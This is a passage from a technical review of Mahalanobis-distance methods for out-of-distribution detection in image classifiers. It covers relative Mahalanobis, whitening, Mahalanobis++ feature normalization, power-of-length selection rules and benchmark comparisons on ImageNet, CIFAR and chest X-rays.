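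Those 503 components were better than the first nine for detecting SVHN house numbers. A class-blind Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 93.94% using only those components and 93.92% using all 512. Kamoi and Kobayashi also split the class-based distance, using components of the features after subtracting the nearest class mean. The last 503 reached 94.05%, while the first nine reached only 88.09%, below the 89.33% of plain Euclidean distance. Kamoi and Kobayashi call their choice of nine arbitrary and note that those components held about 70% of the variance, but nine is also $C-1$ for ten classes.

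Combining the distance with the softmax should improve detection if they use different information. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tuned on SVHN, ODIN alone detected TinyImageNet with an AUROC of 68.2%, the class-blind distance with 74.1%, and the two combined with 86.3%. On the ResNet, however, adding ODIN lowered the class-blind distance's AUROC from 85.1% to 70.0%.

### Whether near and far explain the disagreement

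House numbers are far-OOD for a network trained on CIFAR photographs, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are near-OOD for each other. So the class directions plausibly matter for near-OOD inputs and the other directions for far-OOD inputs.

Ren and colleagues tested the earlier scores on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. When they added directions one at a time, starting with the largest variance, AUROC rose to 79.72% at 76 directions and then fell to about 75% with all 640. Dropping the high-variance directions instead made detection worse. The class-blind distance on its own reached 52.88%, close to chance. With the two datasets swapped, it reached 83.81%, still below the plain score. These results support the explanation, but the SVHN experiment used a different network, and Ren and colleagues didn't try the relative score on SVHN.

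Guo and colleagues report a similar pattern with an 18-layer ResNet. Their dynamic calibration raised average near-OOD AUROC from 68.8% to 79.8%, and they say it also improved the relative score. If the class means have no component in the residual space and $p$ is well above 1, their correction changes the low-variance directions' contribution from $p$ to about $-1$, nearly removing it. Their length normalization may account for part of the gain.

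A larger comparison fits the explanation less well. Janiak and colleagues fitted both scores to ImageNet features from 22 pretrained networks and tested them on five unfamiliar datasets. SSB-Hard and NINCO are usually counted as near-OOD and the other three as far-OOD. The table shows their FPR95 figures, averaged over the networks.

| Unfamiliar set | Plain | Relative | Networks on which relative is better |
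|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 77.0% | 78.8% | 5 of 22 |
| NINCO (near) | 47.3% | 42.9% | 17 of 22 |
| OpenImages-O (far) | 26.3% | 22.3% | 12 of 22 |
| Textures (far) | 39.4% | 36.9% | 12 of 22 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 14.8% | 11.1% | 11 of 22 |

The relative score helps on one near-OOD set, does slightly worse on the other, and on average helps on all three far-OOD sets. How the network was trained is a better predictor of whether the score helps than whether the set is near- or far-OOD. On four of the five networks that were never fine-tuned on ImageNet's thousand classes, the relative score lowered average FPR95 by between 9 and 20 points. On the fifth, DINOv2, which was trained without labels, FPR95 rose from 33.8% to 41.4%. Over the other 17 networks, the average fell only from 38.9% to 38.3%, similar to what Ren and colleagues had found after fine-tuning. Scaling the features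 to length one also removes nearly all of the relative score's average advantage.

The number of classes may also explain why far-OOD detection didn't get worse. A thousand classes can differ along up to 999 directions, and most of these networks have fewer than 999 features, so the cancellation may be incomplete along every direction.

### Low variance and class information are different things

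Janiak and colleagues also recomputed FPR95 using only the $K$ directions with the largest variance, or only the $K$ with the smallest. Some networks came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, did best mainly with the low-variance directions.

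The relative score nevertheless lowered this network's average FPR95 from 53.2% to 39.8%. This is possible because the score removes directions along which the class means agree, rather than directions with low variance. The weight depends on the ratio $b_j$, which can be large even when the class means differ only slightly, provided the variance within classes is tiny. Ren and colleagues found that the useful directions on CIFAR-100 were the 120 or so with the largest variance, but one shouldn't expect this to hold on every network. The defects in MVTec AD are another reason for caution, because they showed up mainly in low-variance directions.

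Janiak and colleagues also found that a large average gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs didn't guarantee good detection. One version of the image network BEiTv2 had larger gaps than another along many directions but detected unfamiliar inputs no better. Average gaps don't measure the spread of the scores, which grows with every direction in the sum.

### The limits of whitening

After whitening, every direction adds the same amount of random variation to the score. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (July 2026) derives from this that, when familiar and unfamiliar features are Gaussian with the same covariance and means that differ by $\Delta$, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends on the whitened length of $\Delta$ and not on its direction. A classifier trained on labelled unfamiliar examples can measure features along $\Delta$ alone, but a detector fitted only to familiar data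 can't, because $\Delta$ can't be estimated from that data.

With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 58.9%, while a linear classifier with access to labelled examples of both datasets reached 95.3%. With a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance reached 91.9% on the same pair. The relative score is one way to choose directions without unfamiliar examples, but it relies on new classes differing along the same directions as the known ones.

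The paper also argues that whitening can suppress a signal lying in high-variance directions. It studies 77 numbers that describe how a network's output vector changes when parts of the network are switched off. If $s_i$ is the share of $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along eigenvector $i$, the squared whitened length is

$$\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta=\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\sum_i\frac{s_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

In four settings, the 10% of directions with the largest variance accounted for between 86% and 94% of $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. The 10% with the smallest variance accounted for at most 0.5% of it, but for between 9% and 27% of the whitened squared length. The paper interprets this larger contribution after whitening as noise.

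These shares alone don't show that whitening does harm. With an exact covariance, a tenth of the directions adds a tenth of the random variation, so directions that supply 9% to 27% of the separation are at least about as useful as the average direction. The harm has to come from errors in the estimated small eigenvalues, which the paper also mentions, or from features that aren't Gaussian.

Direct evidence comes from a test that moved the covariance in steps from full whitening to a multiple of the identity, which gives Euclidean distance. AUROC rose in four of the six settings shown, for example from 86.8% to 90.8% for newsgroup posts against film reviews, and fell by 1.0 and 3.0 points in the other two. Whitening did better in the house-number test on ordinary network features, so the result for these 77 numbers may not apply to such features.

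### Networks that keep only the class directions

Training can also remove the directions that a detector needs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, study networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite images. The features that distinguish tissue slides from other images are the same in every class, so they don't help predict the label. Training therefore doesn't encourage the network to represent them, and regularisation discourages unused features.

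They measure the result with the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised eigenvalues. It equals $n$ if the variance is spread evenly over $n$ directions. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but on six of eight datasets the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. On five of those six, variation within classes made up at most 7% of the total variance. The two datasets outside that range contain photographs of rocks and of rubbish, which vary a lot within each class.

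Yang and colleagues argue that the Mahalanobis distance can't detect a change of domain from such features. If familiar and unfamiliar vectors both have almost no length outside the class subspace, a term $\lambda I$ in the covariance limits how much the directions outside it can add to the distance. The argument depends on that term, because without it the distance compares a deviation with the familiar variance in the same direction, and a tiny deviation can count for a lot. Their own measurements also show some signal outside the subspace, where unfamiliar inputs had more length than familiar ones in 38 of 40 data splits. The Mahalanobis distance was also the best of eight scores on the ResNet-50 for pictures from another domain.

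The table gives its FPR95 averaged over the eight datasets. Yang and colleagues define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

| Network | Different domain | New class, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, not fine-tuned | 1.09% | 81.21% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.30% | 68.30% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 25.55% | 70.12% |
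| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | 13.94% | 59.07% |

Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the familiar classes made it better at detecting new classes and much worse at detecting a new domain. These results therefore fit a distinction between new classes and changed domains better than one between near and far. Yang and colleagues didn't test the relative score, but with so few classes it would not respond to any change of domain that leaves the linear class scores unchanged.

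Their remedy changes the training. For each training image, they take DINOv2's feature vector, remove the directions that separate the class means, and train the ResNet to predict the remainder while it also learns the classes. They discard DINOv2 afterwards, so the finished network needs no extra computation to run. The new training lowered FPR95 by more than 11 points in both columns and slightly raised average classification accuracy. But a threshold that catches 95% of images from new classes in the same domain would still flag 59% of images from familiar classes.

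## Mahalanobis++: scaling every feature vector to length one

Müller and Hein kept the 2018 score but changed the features. Their method, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its Euclidean length (L2 normalization). It normalizes the training vectors before fitting the class means and the tied covariance, and each new vector before scoring it.

Müller and Hein wanted to explain why the plain Mahalanobis score works so unevenly on pretrained ImageNet networks. The transformer SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 84.5% for a vision transformer trained with a recipe called augreg (augmentation and regularization). But the plain score is much worse at detecting OOD images on SwinV2-B. On NINCO, a near-OOD set whose makers removed images of ImageNet classes by hand, its FPR95 is 58.2% on SwinV2-B and 31.3% on the augreg network. They traced this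 difference to the lengths of the feature vectors.

### How long a Gaussian feature vector should be

If the features of a class follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared length of a feature vector has the average

$$E\lVert z\rVert^2=\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma .$$

Müller and Hein also derive its variance, which simplifies to

$$\operatorname{Var}\lVert z\rVert^2=2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)+4\mu^\top\Sigma\mu .$$

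With many features, the variance of a vector's length is small compared with the square of its average length, because the random deviations in the individual features largely average out. For example, SwinV2-B has 1,024 features. If each has variance 1 and the class mean has length 32, the squared length averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of about 78. The length is then about 45 with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so nearly all vectors of the class have a length within 4% of the average.

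Lengths vary more if a few directions hold most of the variance, so a large number of features doesn't guarantee similar lengths. Müller and Hein therefore drew random vectors from Gaussians with the class means and covariance estimated from SwinV2-B's features. The lengths of these simulated vectors varied little within each class. The lengths of the real training vectors varied much more, both within and between classes, and their distribution had heavy tails, with extreme lengths far more common than under a Gaussian. The augreg network was the exception, with lengths close to those expected under the Gaussians.

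The features themselves had heavy tails too. Müller and Hein subtracted the class means and compared the deviations along three directions with a normal distribution. On SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another transformer, large deviations were much more frequent than under a normal distribution. Varying lengths alone can cause this, because a mixture of tightly and widely spread vectors has heavier tails than one Gaussian with the same variance.

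### How badly one covariance fits the classes

To test whether the classes really share one covariance $\Sigma$, Müller and Hein whiten the features with it and compute, for each class covariance $\Sigma_c$,

$$A_c=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c-\Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

For a direction $u$ of length one, $u^\top A_c u$ is the variance of class $c$ divided by the shared variance, minus one. It is zero if the two agree and 0.5 if the class has one and a half times the shared variance. The measure is the average square of this number over all directions,

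$$E_u\big[(u^\top A_cu)^2\big]=\frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_c^2)+(\operatorname{tr}A_c)^2}{d(d+2)},$$

which they then average over the thousand classes.

On SwinV2-B the measure was 0.26 before normalization and 0.12 after it. The square roots give the typical difference between a class's variance and the shared variance, which was about 51% before and 35% after. Sampling error explains very little of this, since with 1,300 images per class and Gaussian features it would add only about $2/1300$, or 0.0015, to the measure.

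The table lists the measure and the FPR95 on NINCO for eight networks, all pretrained on a larger image collection and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last four share the ViT-B/16 architecture.

| Network | Deviation before | Deviation after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3% | 22.4% |
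| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7% | 23.8% |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 57.2% | 35.8% |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ViT-B, miil | 0.12 | 0.09 | 56.2% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |

The measure fell on every network except the augreg one, which is also the only one of the eight that got worse at detection. But it doesn't predict which networks detect well without normalization. The augreg2 network has a much lower deviation than ConvNeXtV2-B but more than twice its FPR95, so unequal class variances explain only part of the poor detection.

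### Why short vectors pass as familiar

Müller and Hein plotted the length of each SwinV2-B test vector against its Mahalanobis score. Longer vectors got larger scores whether or not the image was familiar, so unfamiliar images with short vectors passed as familiar.

They confirmed this by multiplying the NINCO vectors by a factor $\alpha$ and leaving the ImageNet vectors unchanged. With $\alpha=2$, the detector flagged every NINCO image as unfamiliar. With $\alpha$ around 0.5, it accepted all of them, and it did the same with $\alpha=0$, which makes every NINCO vector zero.

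This last result is possible because, in high dimension, typical members of a Gaussian class aren't near its mean. The training vectors of SwinV2-B have an average squared distance of exactly 1,024 from their own class means, because they deviate a little in all 1,024 directions. The zero vector has no such random deviations, so its squared distance to class $c$ is only $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. The detector accepts it if this distance is below the threshold for even one class, so at least one class mean must have been that close to the origin.

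The same mechanism explains why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept plain black or single-colour images, a failure others had reported before. These images should be very easy to reject, but they produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors.

Müller and Hein found that on many networks the NINCO vectors tend to be longer than those of ImageNet, which contradicts earlier claims that unfamiliar inputs can be recognised by their short vectors. The plain score catches unfamiliar images more easily when their vectors are long. But familiar images with long vectors also get large scores, which raises the threshold needed to let 95% of familiar images through.

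### Two classes with lengths 10 and 30

A small example shows both effects. The vectors of class A have length 10, those of class B have length 30, and both classes have the same angular spread. In one direction where both class means are zero, the components have a standard deviation of a tenth of the vector length, which is 1 for class A and 3 for class B. The variances are 1 and 9, so the tied variance is 5 if the classes are equally large.

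Two unfamiliar vectors, of lengths 10 and 30, each have a component along this direction equal to 0.3 of their length, which is three times the ratio for a typical member of either class. The table shows how much this component adds to each vector's squared distance. The amount is the same for both class means.

| Vector | Component | Added before normalization | Added after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, one standard deviation out | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
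| Class B, one standard deviation out | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar, length 10 | 3 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar, length 30 | 9 | 16.2 | 9 |

If the components are Gaussian and the score depends only on this direction, the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar vectors is about 4.9 before normalization. The short unfamiliar vector passes easily, with the same score as an ordinary member of class B. The detector wrongly flags about 10% of class B and almost none of class A.

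After normalization, the standard deviation is 0.1 in both classes, so the tied variance of 0.01 matches both. With a threshold of 3.8, the detector catches both unfamiliar vectors and flags 5% of each class. The long unfamiliar vector's score falls from 16.2 to 9 because its length no longer raises it.

SwinV2-B shows the same imbalance among the familiar images it rejects. Müller and Hein found that, at the usual threshold, the rejected ImageNet test images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes without normalization and 728 with it. If each of the 50,000 test images had the same 5% chance of rejection, about 923 classes would lose at least one image. Normalization spreads the false alarms more evenly, but some classes still have many more than others.

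### Why standardizing or whitening would not help

A more familiar way to rescale features is to standardize them, dividing each feature by its standard deviation over the training set. This has no effect on the Mahalanobis score, and neither does whitening. Both are linear maps. If $T$ is any invertible matrix and every feature vector $z$ becomes $Tz+b$, then the refitted means are $T\mu_c+b$ and the refitted covariance is $T\Sigma T^\top$. The new squared distance is

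$$(Tz-T\mu_c)^\top(T\Sigma T^\top)^{-1}(Tz-T\mu_c)=(z-\mu_c)^\top T^\top T^{-\top}\Sigma^{-1}T^{-1}T(z-\mu_c),$$

where $T^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $T^\top$. The matrices cancel and leave the old distance. The inverse covariance undoes any linear rescaling, rotation or mixing of the features.

L2 normalization divides each vector by its own length, so it sends $z$ and $2z$ to the same point, which no invertible linear map can do. It therefore removes the outward stretching in every class that Kamoi and Kobayashi described.

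Shrinkage breaks the invariance, because a linear map generally changes the covariance without changing the shrinkage target to match. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.04 and $\rho=0.1$, the average variance is 2.02 and the shrunk variances are 3.80 and 0.24. A deviation of 1 in the second feature then adds about 4.2 to the squared distance. Standardizing first makes the covariance the identity, so shrinkage changes nothing. The same deviation is then 5 standard deviations and adds 25.

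Preprocessing can therefore cancel the shrinkage. Standardizing correlated features cancels part of it, and whitening cancels all of it. Only rotations and rescaling all features by the same factor still leave the shrunk score unchanged.

A fixed term added to the covariance diagonal needs a new value after L2 normalization, because vectors of length one have a total variance of at most 1. With 1,024 features, the average variance per feature is then below 0.001. Defard and colleagues' $\varepsilon=0.01$ would be more than ten times that average, so the score would behave much like a Euclidean distance.

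### Results on 44 ImageNet networks

Müller and Hein tested 44 publicly available networks on the same five unfamiliar sets that Janiak and colleagues used. The networks included transformers, convolutional networks and one built from simple fully connected layers. The table gives FPR95 averaged over all 44.

| Score | Average of five sets | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 52.7% | 58.9% |
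| ViM | 41.9% | 54.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, normalized | 48.9% | 61.5% |
| Class covariances kept separate, normalized | 56.3% | 61.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalized | 38.9% | 43.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Mahalanobis, normalized | 34.9% | 42.9% |

ViM combines the class scores with the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the 1,000th nearest training vector.

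Normalization lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score by 7.6 points, and by 10.9 points on NINCO. The NINCO figure may be more trustworthy, because the other sets contain some images that belong to ImageNet classes. Part of the average reduction comes from one network, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, whose FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without that network, the average reduction is still about 6.6 points.

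Discarding the length isn't enough by itself, and much of the normalized Mahalanobis score's performance still comes from the covariance. The nearest-neighbour score also uses vectors of length one, and cosine similarity uses only the angle between a feature vector and a vector representing each class, but both do much worse. On SwinV2-B, cosine similarity had an FPR95 of 45.9% on NINCO, compared with 31.3% for the normalized Mahalanobis score, and it beat that score on only two of the 44 networks.

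Normalization doesn't make separate class covariances practical on ImageNet either. On normalized features, DDU's mixture of Gaussians had a higher FPR95 than the plain softmax, as one would expect given the estimation error in covariances fitted to about 1,300 images each.

Müller and Hein also tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple synthetic images that had fooled earlier detectors. They count a kind as failed if the detector accepts at least 10% of its images. Normalization reduced the number of failures from 10 to none for SwinV2-B and from 14 to none for a vision transformer with CLIP pretraining. Over the 39 networks they list, the average fell from 9.1 to 3.3.

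After normalization, 19 of the 39 networks passed every synthetic-image test, but ConvNeXt-B, trained on ImageNet alone, still failed 15 of 17, down from 16. In such a network, the feature vectors of noise images must also point in directions similar to those of familiar images, so removing differences in length can't separate the two.

On CIFAR-100, normalization lowered FPR95 for all eight networks, and the average fell from 52.5% to 44.1%. FPR95 fell from 40.1% to 26.0% for a small SwinV2, but only from 76.6% to 74.5% for a 34-layer ResNet. The average drop of 8.4 points is slightly larger than the 7.6 on ImageNet, although Müller and Hein describe the gains on CIFAR-100 as smaller and suggest that the plain score has fewer problems on small datasets. The two sets of networks differ, so comparing the gains doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset.

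### The three networks that got worse

Normalization raised the average FPR95 on three of the 44 networks. Two are augreg transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and the third is a ResNet-50.

| Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L, augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |

Normalization had nothing to correct in the two transformers. Müller and Hein point out that the feature lengths in these models already behave as the Gaussian model predicts. The lengths vary little and don't correlate with the score, and the class variances agree well.

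That explains why normalization didn't help, but not why it made detection worse. If length carried no information, removing it should have left FPR95 about the same, but on NINCO FPR95 rose by more than four points on both networks. A likely reason is that when the feature vectors of familiar inputs have nearly constant length, an unusual length is evidence that an input is unfamiliar. Normalization removes this evidence, which is worth doing only if the lengths for familiar inputs are too irregular for the Gaussian to use. The vision transformer in Guo and colleagues' comparison was a similar exception.

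The training recipe seems to matter more than the architecture. The augreg and augreg2 networks have the same architecture and start from the same pretrained weights, but augreg2 was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different image augmentations. Augreg2 is slightly more accurate, yet its plain Mahalanobis score had an average FPR95 of 54.2%, more than twice that of augreg. Normalization lowered augreg2's average to 38.2%. Fine-tuning alone can therefore determine whether normalization helps. Müller and Hein don't know what in the augreg recipe makes the features so regular.

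The paper does not explain the ResNet-50's results, which differed by the type of unfamiliar image. Normalization lowered average FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on the two near-OOD sets but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on the three far-OOD sets. A 101-layer ResNet showed the same split, with a rise from 27.7% to 33.4% on the far sets. Feature-vector length apparently helped these networks recognise images very unlike those in ImageNet and hindered them on similar ones. Overall, the ResNet-50's FPR95 got worse, but its AUROC improved from 86.5% to 87.5%.

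Normalization is a sensible default because it improved 41 networks, often by ten points or more, and hurt only three, by two to three points. One way to look for the exceptions without unfamiliar data is to compare the real feature lengths with lengths drawn from the fitted Gaussians. The augreg transformers would stand out in this check, but the ResNet-50 might not.

### Normalization during training and afterwards

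Several earlier methods normalized features for OOD detection, but they also did so while training the network. SSD (Sehwag and colleagues, 2021) trains with a contrastive loss, which reduces the angles between the feature vectors of related images and increases the angles between others. It then applies a Mahalanobis distance to the normalized vectors. CIDER (Ming and colleagues, 2023) also trains normalized features contrastively and adds a loss term that spreads the classes over the sphere, but it scores inputs by their nearest neighbours. Haas and colleagues (2023) normalize a classifier's features both in training and in use, and report better results on the tests that Mukhoti and colleagues had used. They suspect that their training makes the features of each class collapse early towards a single point, which could help detection.

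If the loss depends only on the directions of the feature vectors, training doesn't directly control their lengths, so a detector has good reason to ignore them. For example, without normalization, the contrastive ResNet-50 among the 44 networks has an FPR95 of 95.5%, about the same as accepting 95% of all images at random. Müller and Hein saw the same problem in two contrastive networks trained on CIFAR-10, where normalization raised AUROC from 64.2% to 96.8% in one and from 59.0% to 96.8% in the other.

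An ordinary classifier uses the lengths of its feature vectors, because a longer vector in the same direction generally makes the softmax more confident. Scaling the vectors to length one after training therefore discards something the network learned to use, and it wasn't obvious in advance that this would help. Müller and Hein's main contribution is showing that it usually does. The method also requires no retraining, which is a considerable practical advantage because most users of large pretrained networks can't retrain them.

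They illustrate this advantage by comparing SSD on a ResNet-50, which has an FPR95 of about 66%, with Mahalanobis++ on a large ConvNeXtV2, which has 18.4%. But most of that gap comes from using different networks. On their own two ResNet-50s, Mahalanobis++ has an FPR95 of about 60% on NINCO, so the methods differ by about six percentage points on comparable networks.

### Dividing by a power of the length

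Removing the length entirely helps most networks and hurts a few, so an intermediate treatment might be better than either extreme. Janiak and colleagues divide each vector by a power of its length,

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^\beta},$$

and then fit the means and tied covariance as usual. The new length is $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta=0$ the features stay as they are, and with $\beta=1$ the method is Mahalanobis++.

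Two vectors of length 10 and 30 have a length ratio of 3. With $\beta=0.5$ the lengths become 3.2 and 5.5, and the ratio drops to 1.7. With $\beta=-1$ they become 100 and 900, and the ratio rises to 9. With $\beta=2$ they become 0.1 and 0.033, so the longer vector becomes the shorter one. Janiak and colleagues describe values above 1 as a strong contraction. However, rescaling all vectors by the same factor doesn't change the refitted score, so only the ratios between lengths matter. At $\beta=2$ the ratios are as large as at $\beta=0$, but reversed.

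The best $\beta$ for a given network depends on the unfamiliar data, which isn't available in advance. Janiak and colleagues therefore choose $\beta$ from two properties of the familiar features, measured on ImageNet training images that they set aside.

The local intrinsic dimension describes how many directions the data spread into around a typical point. If $r_j$ is the distance from a vector to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate for that vector is

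$$m(z)=-\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1},\qquad k=50 .$$

When data fill an $m$-dimensional region evenly, the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows like $r^m$, and the formula gives roughly $m$. The method averages the formula's result over all vectors.

The spectral slope $s$ describes how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the tied covariance's eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. The slope is negative, and a steeper line means that a smaller share of the directions holds most of the variance.

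The selection then has four steps:

1. Choose a grid of values of $\beta$ between $-2$ and $2$.
2. For each value, transform the features and compute $P(\beta)=m(\beta)\,\lvert s(\beta)\rvert$.
3. Average the values of $P$ at the two ends of the grid.
4. Pick the $\beta$ inside the grid whose $P$ is farthest from that average, in either direction.

For example, if $P$ is 2 and 4 at the ends, the reference value is 3, and the method would choose an interior $\beta$ where $P$ is 6 over one where $P$ is 2.5. When the curve has no clear peak or trough, it takes the $\beta$ with the largest $P$.

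### What the chosen power achieves

Janiak and colleagues tested 21 networks. The table gives FPR95, averaged over the same five unfamiliar sets, for nine of these networks, and the average over all 21.

| Network | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=1$ | Chosen $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ViT-L, augreg | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| EVA02-B, pretrained only | 53.4% | 44.6% | 40.6% |
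| ViT-B, CLIP, ImageNet-12k | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| DeiT3-L | 36.6% | 34.2% | 33.4% |
| DINOv2 | 33.8% | 34.5% | 33.8% |
| ViT-S, augreg | 51.0% | 41.6% | 42.6% |
| EVA02-B, fine-tuned twice | 40.8% | 38.2% | 39.5% |
| EVA02-L | 37.0% | 37.8% | 40.2% |
| Average of 21 | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |

The rule recovers the performance that normalization loses on the two larger augreg transformers. Müller and Hein saw FPR95 rise on the same published weights, so two groups have found this exception independently. Over all 21 networks, the chosen $\beta$ beats $\beta=1$ on 13, ties on two and loses on six.

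The rule's average gain over plain normalization ($\beta=1$) is only 0.4 points, all of it from the two augreg transformers and the pretrained EVA02-B. On the other 18 networks, $\beta=1$ is very slightly better on average. Picking the better of $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$ for each network with hindsight would give an average of 37.3%, about the same as the rule's 37.2%. On the 12 networks in Janiak and colleagues' main comparison, the gain is 0.7 points, from 36.0% to 35.3%.

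Differences between experiments can be much larger than that. For the augreg ViT-B with unchanged features, Janiak and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 35.7%, while Müller and Hein report 25.7%. Their accuracies also differ, at 78.5% and 84.5% respectively, so the two groups may have prepared the images differently. Normalization has nearly the same effect in both papers, but their absolute figures aren't comparable.

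Janiak and colleagues also searched for the best $\beta$ in steps of 0.25, using the unfamiliar data to judge each value. The best value varied widely between networks and between unfamiliar sets, and was sometimes negative, so a rule that gives one $\beta$ per network can't be optimal on every set. In their box plots, the chosen $\beta$ leaves a smaller gap in FPR95 to the best one than $\beta=0$ or $\beta=1$ does on each of the five sets.

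For single networks, the gap between the chosen $\beta$ and the best one can still be large. On EVA02-L, the $\beta$ chosen by the rule gave an FPR95 of 41.7% on NINCO, while unchanged features ($\beta=0$) gave 35.6%, so the chosen value was at least six points worse than the best. On a small augreg transformer, the chosen value gave 53.1% and $\beta=1$ gave 50.5%, a gap of at least 2.6 points.

### Whether the selection rule has a sound basis

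The rule is based on a correlation observed across networks with unchanged features, where a lower product $m\lvert s\rvert$ tended to accompany better detection. Within one network, however, the rule usually picks the $\beta$ with the *highest* product, because the curve of $P$ most often has a peak. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation across networks does not necessarily show which $\beta$ suits a particular network.

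Another difficulty is that whitening the features after applying $\phi_\beta$ leaves every score unchanged, as long as the covariance has no shrinkage or added term. But whitening makes all eigenvalues equal, so the slope and the product become zero for every $\beta$. The product therefore depends on something that has no effect on the detector. It can still be informative about networks as people train them, but it can't be what makes a detector succeed or fail. Janiak and colleagues regularize the covariance to make it invertible, which weakens this argument somewhat.

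They give a mechanistic account based on instability, their term for the variance of the log scores of familiar inputs. Whitening doesn't change this variance, which makes it a better candidate for an explanation. They model instability using the log of the local dimension, the slope, and a measure of how far the log eigenvalues depart from a straight line. They fit the coefficients separately for each network. The median rank correlation between modeled and true instability over the values of $\beta$ was about 0.54, which is moderate for a model with three fitted coefficients. Low instability among familiar inputs also doesn't ensure that unfamiliar ones score higher.

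For now, $\beta=1$ remains the simpler choice on a new network. The selection rule is most useful for guarding against cases where normalization does harm.

### An independent comparison

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) included both versions of the Mahalanobis score among 22 detectors in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. Their main experiments use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They trained VGG-13, a small convolutional network, from scratch with three losses, fine-tuned a vision transformer, and repeated each training run with five random seeds.

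They rank detectors by a measure that also covers the classifier's mistakes: the risk that the system accepts an input and gets it wrong, averaged over all possible thresholds. For the OOD tests they leave out familiar images that the network misclassified, so flagging those doesn't improve a detector's score. They then use statistical tests to find which detectors can't be distinguished from the best one.

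Normalization improved the Mahalanobis score in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and in 61% on the vision transformer. This confirms the direction of the effect on networks that Müller and Hein hadn't used, though the margin on the transformer is thin. But the normalized score rarely reached the top group. The leading methods on VGG-13 used the class scores or the distance to class boundaries and class directions. On the transformer, most of the leading methods measured how badly the main directions of the training data reconstruct a feature vector.

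This is less favourable than Müller and Hein's CIFAR-100 results, where the normalized score had the best average. Five of their eight CIFAR-100 networks were pretrained, and they compared the score with a partly different set of detectors. The classes had also contracted much more tightly around their means on VGG-13 than on the fine-tuned transformer, which favours scores based on class directions and boundaries.

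Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 47 networks on ImageNet. The normalized score was the best detector in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other, while the plain Mahalanobis score was best in 6%. The two studies agree that normalization usually improves the Mahalanobis score, and that the normalized score is among the strongest detectors on large ImageNet networks. On small networks trained from scratch, normalization also improves the score, but other methods still tend to beat it.

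## Chest X-rays: the best layer depends on what is unfamiliar

Most of the detectors compared so far take their feature vectors from the penultimate (last hidden) layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, tested this choice on chest X-rays by computing the Mahalanobis score after every operation of a network. The score was close to chance at the last hidden layer on scans that it detected moderately well at other layers. They concluded that no single layer, and no single weighting of layers, suits every kind of unfamiliar scan.

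### Three tests

The scans come from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays labelled for several conditions. Anthony and Kamnitsas trained a ResNet18 and a VGG16 on parts of it. They call each network operation, such as a convolution, batch normalisation or ReLU, a module, and a ResNet18 has about 60 of them. After each module they averaged every feature map over its positions, as Lee and colleagues had done in 2018. They then fitted a mean and, unlike Lee and colleagues, a separate covariance to each class. Their score is the distance to the nearest class, without the log-determinant.

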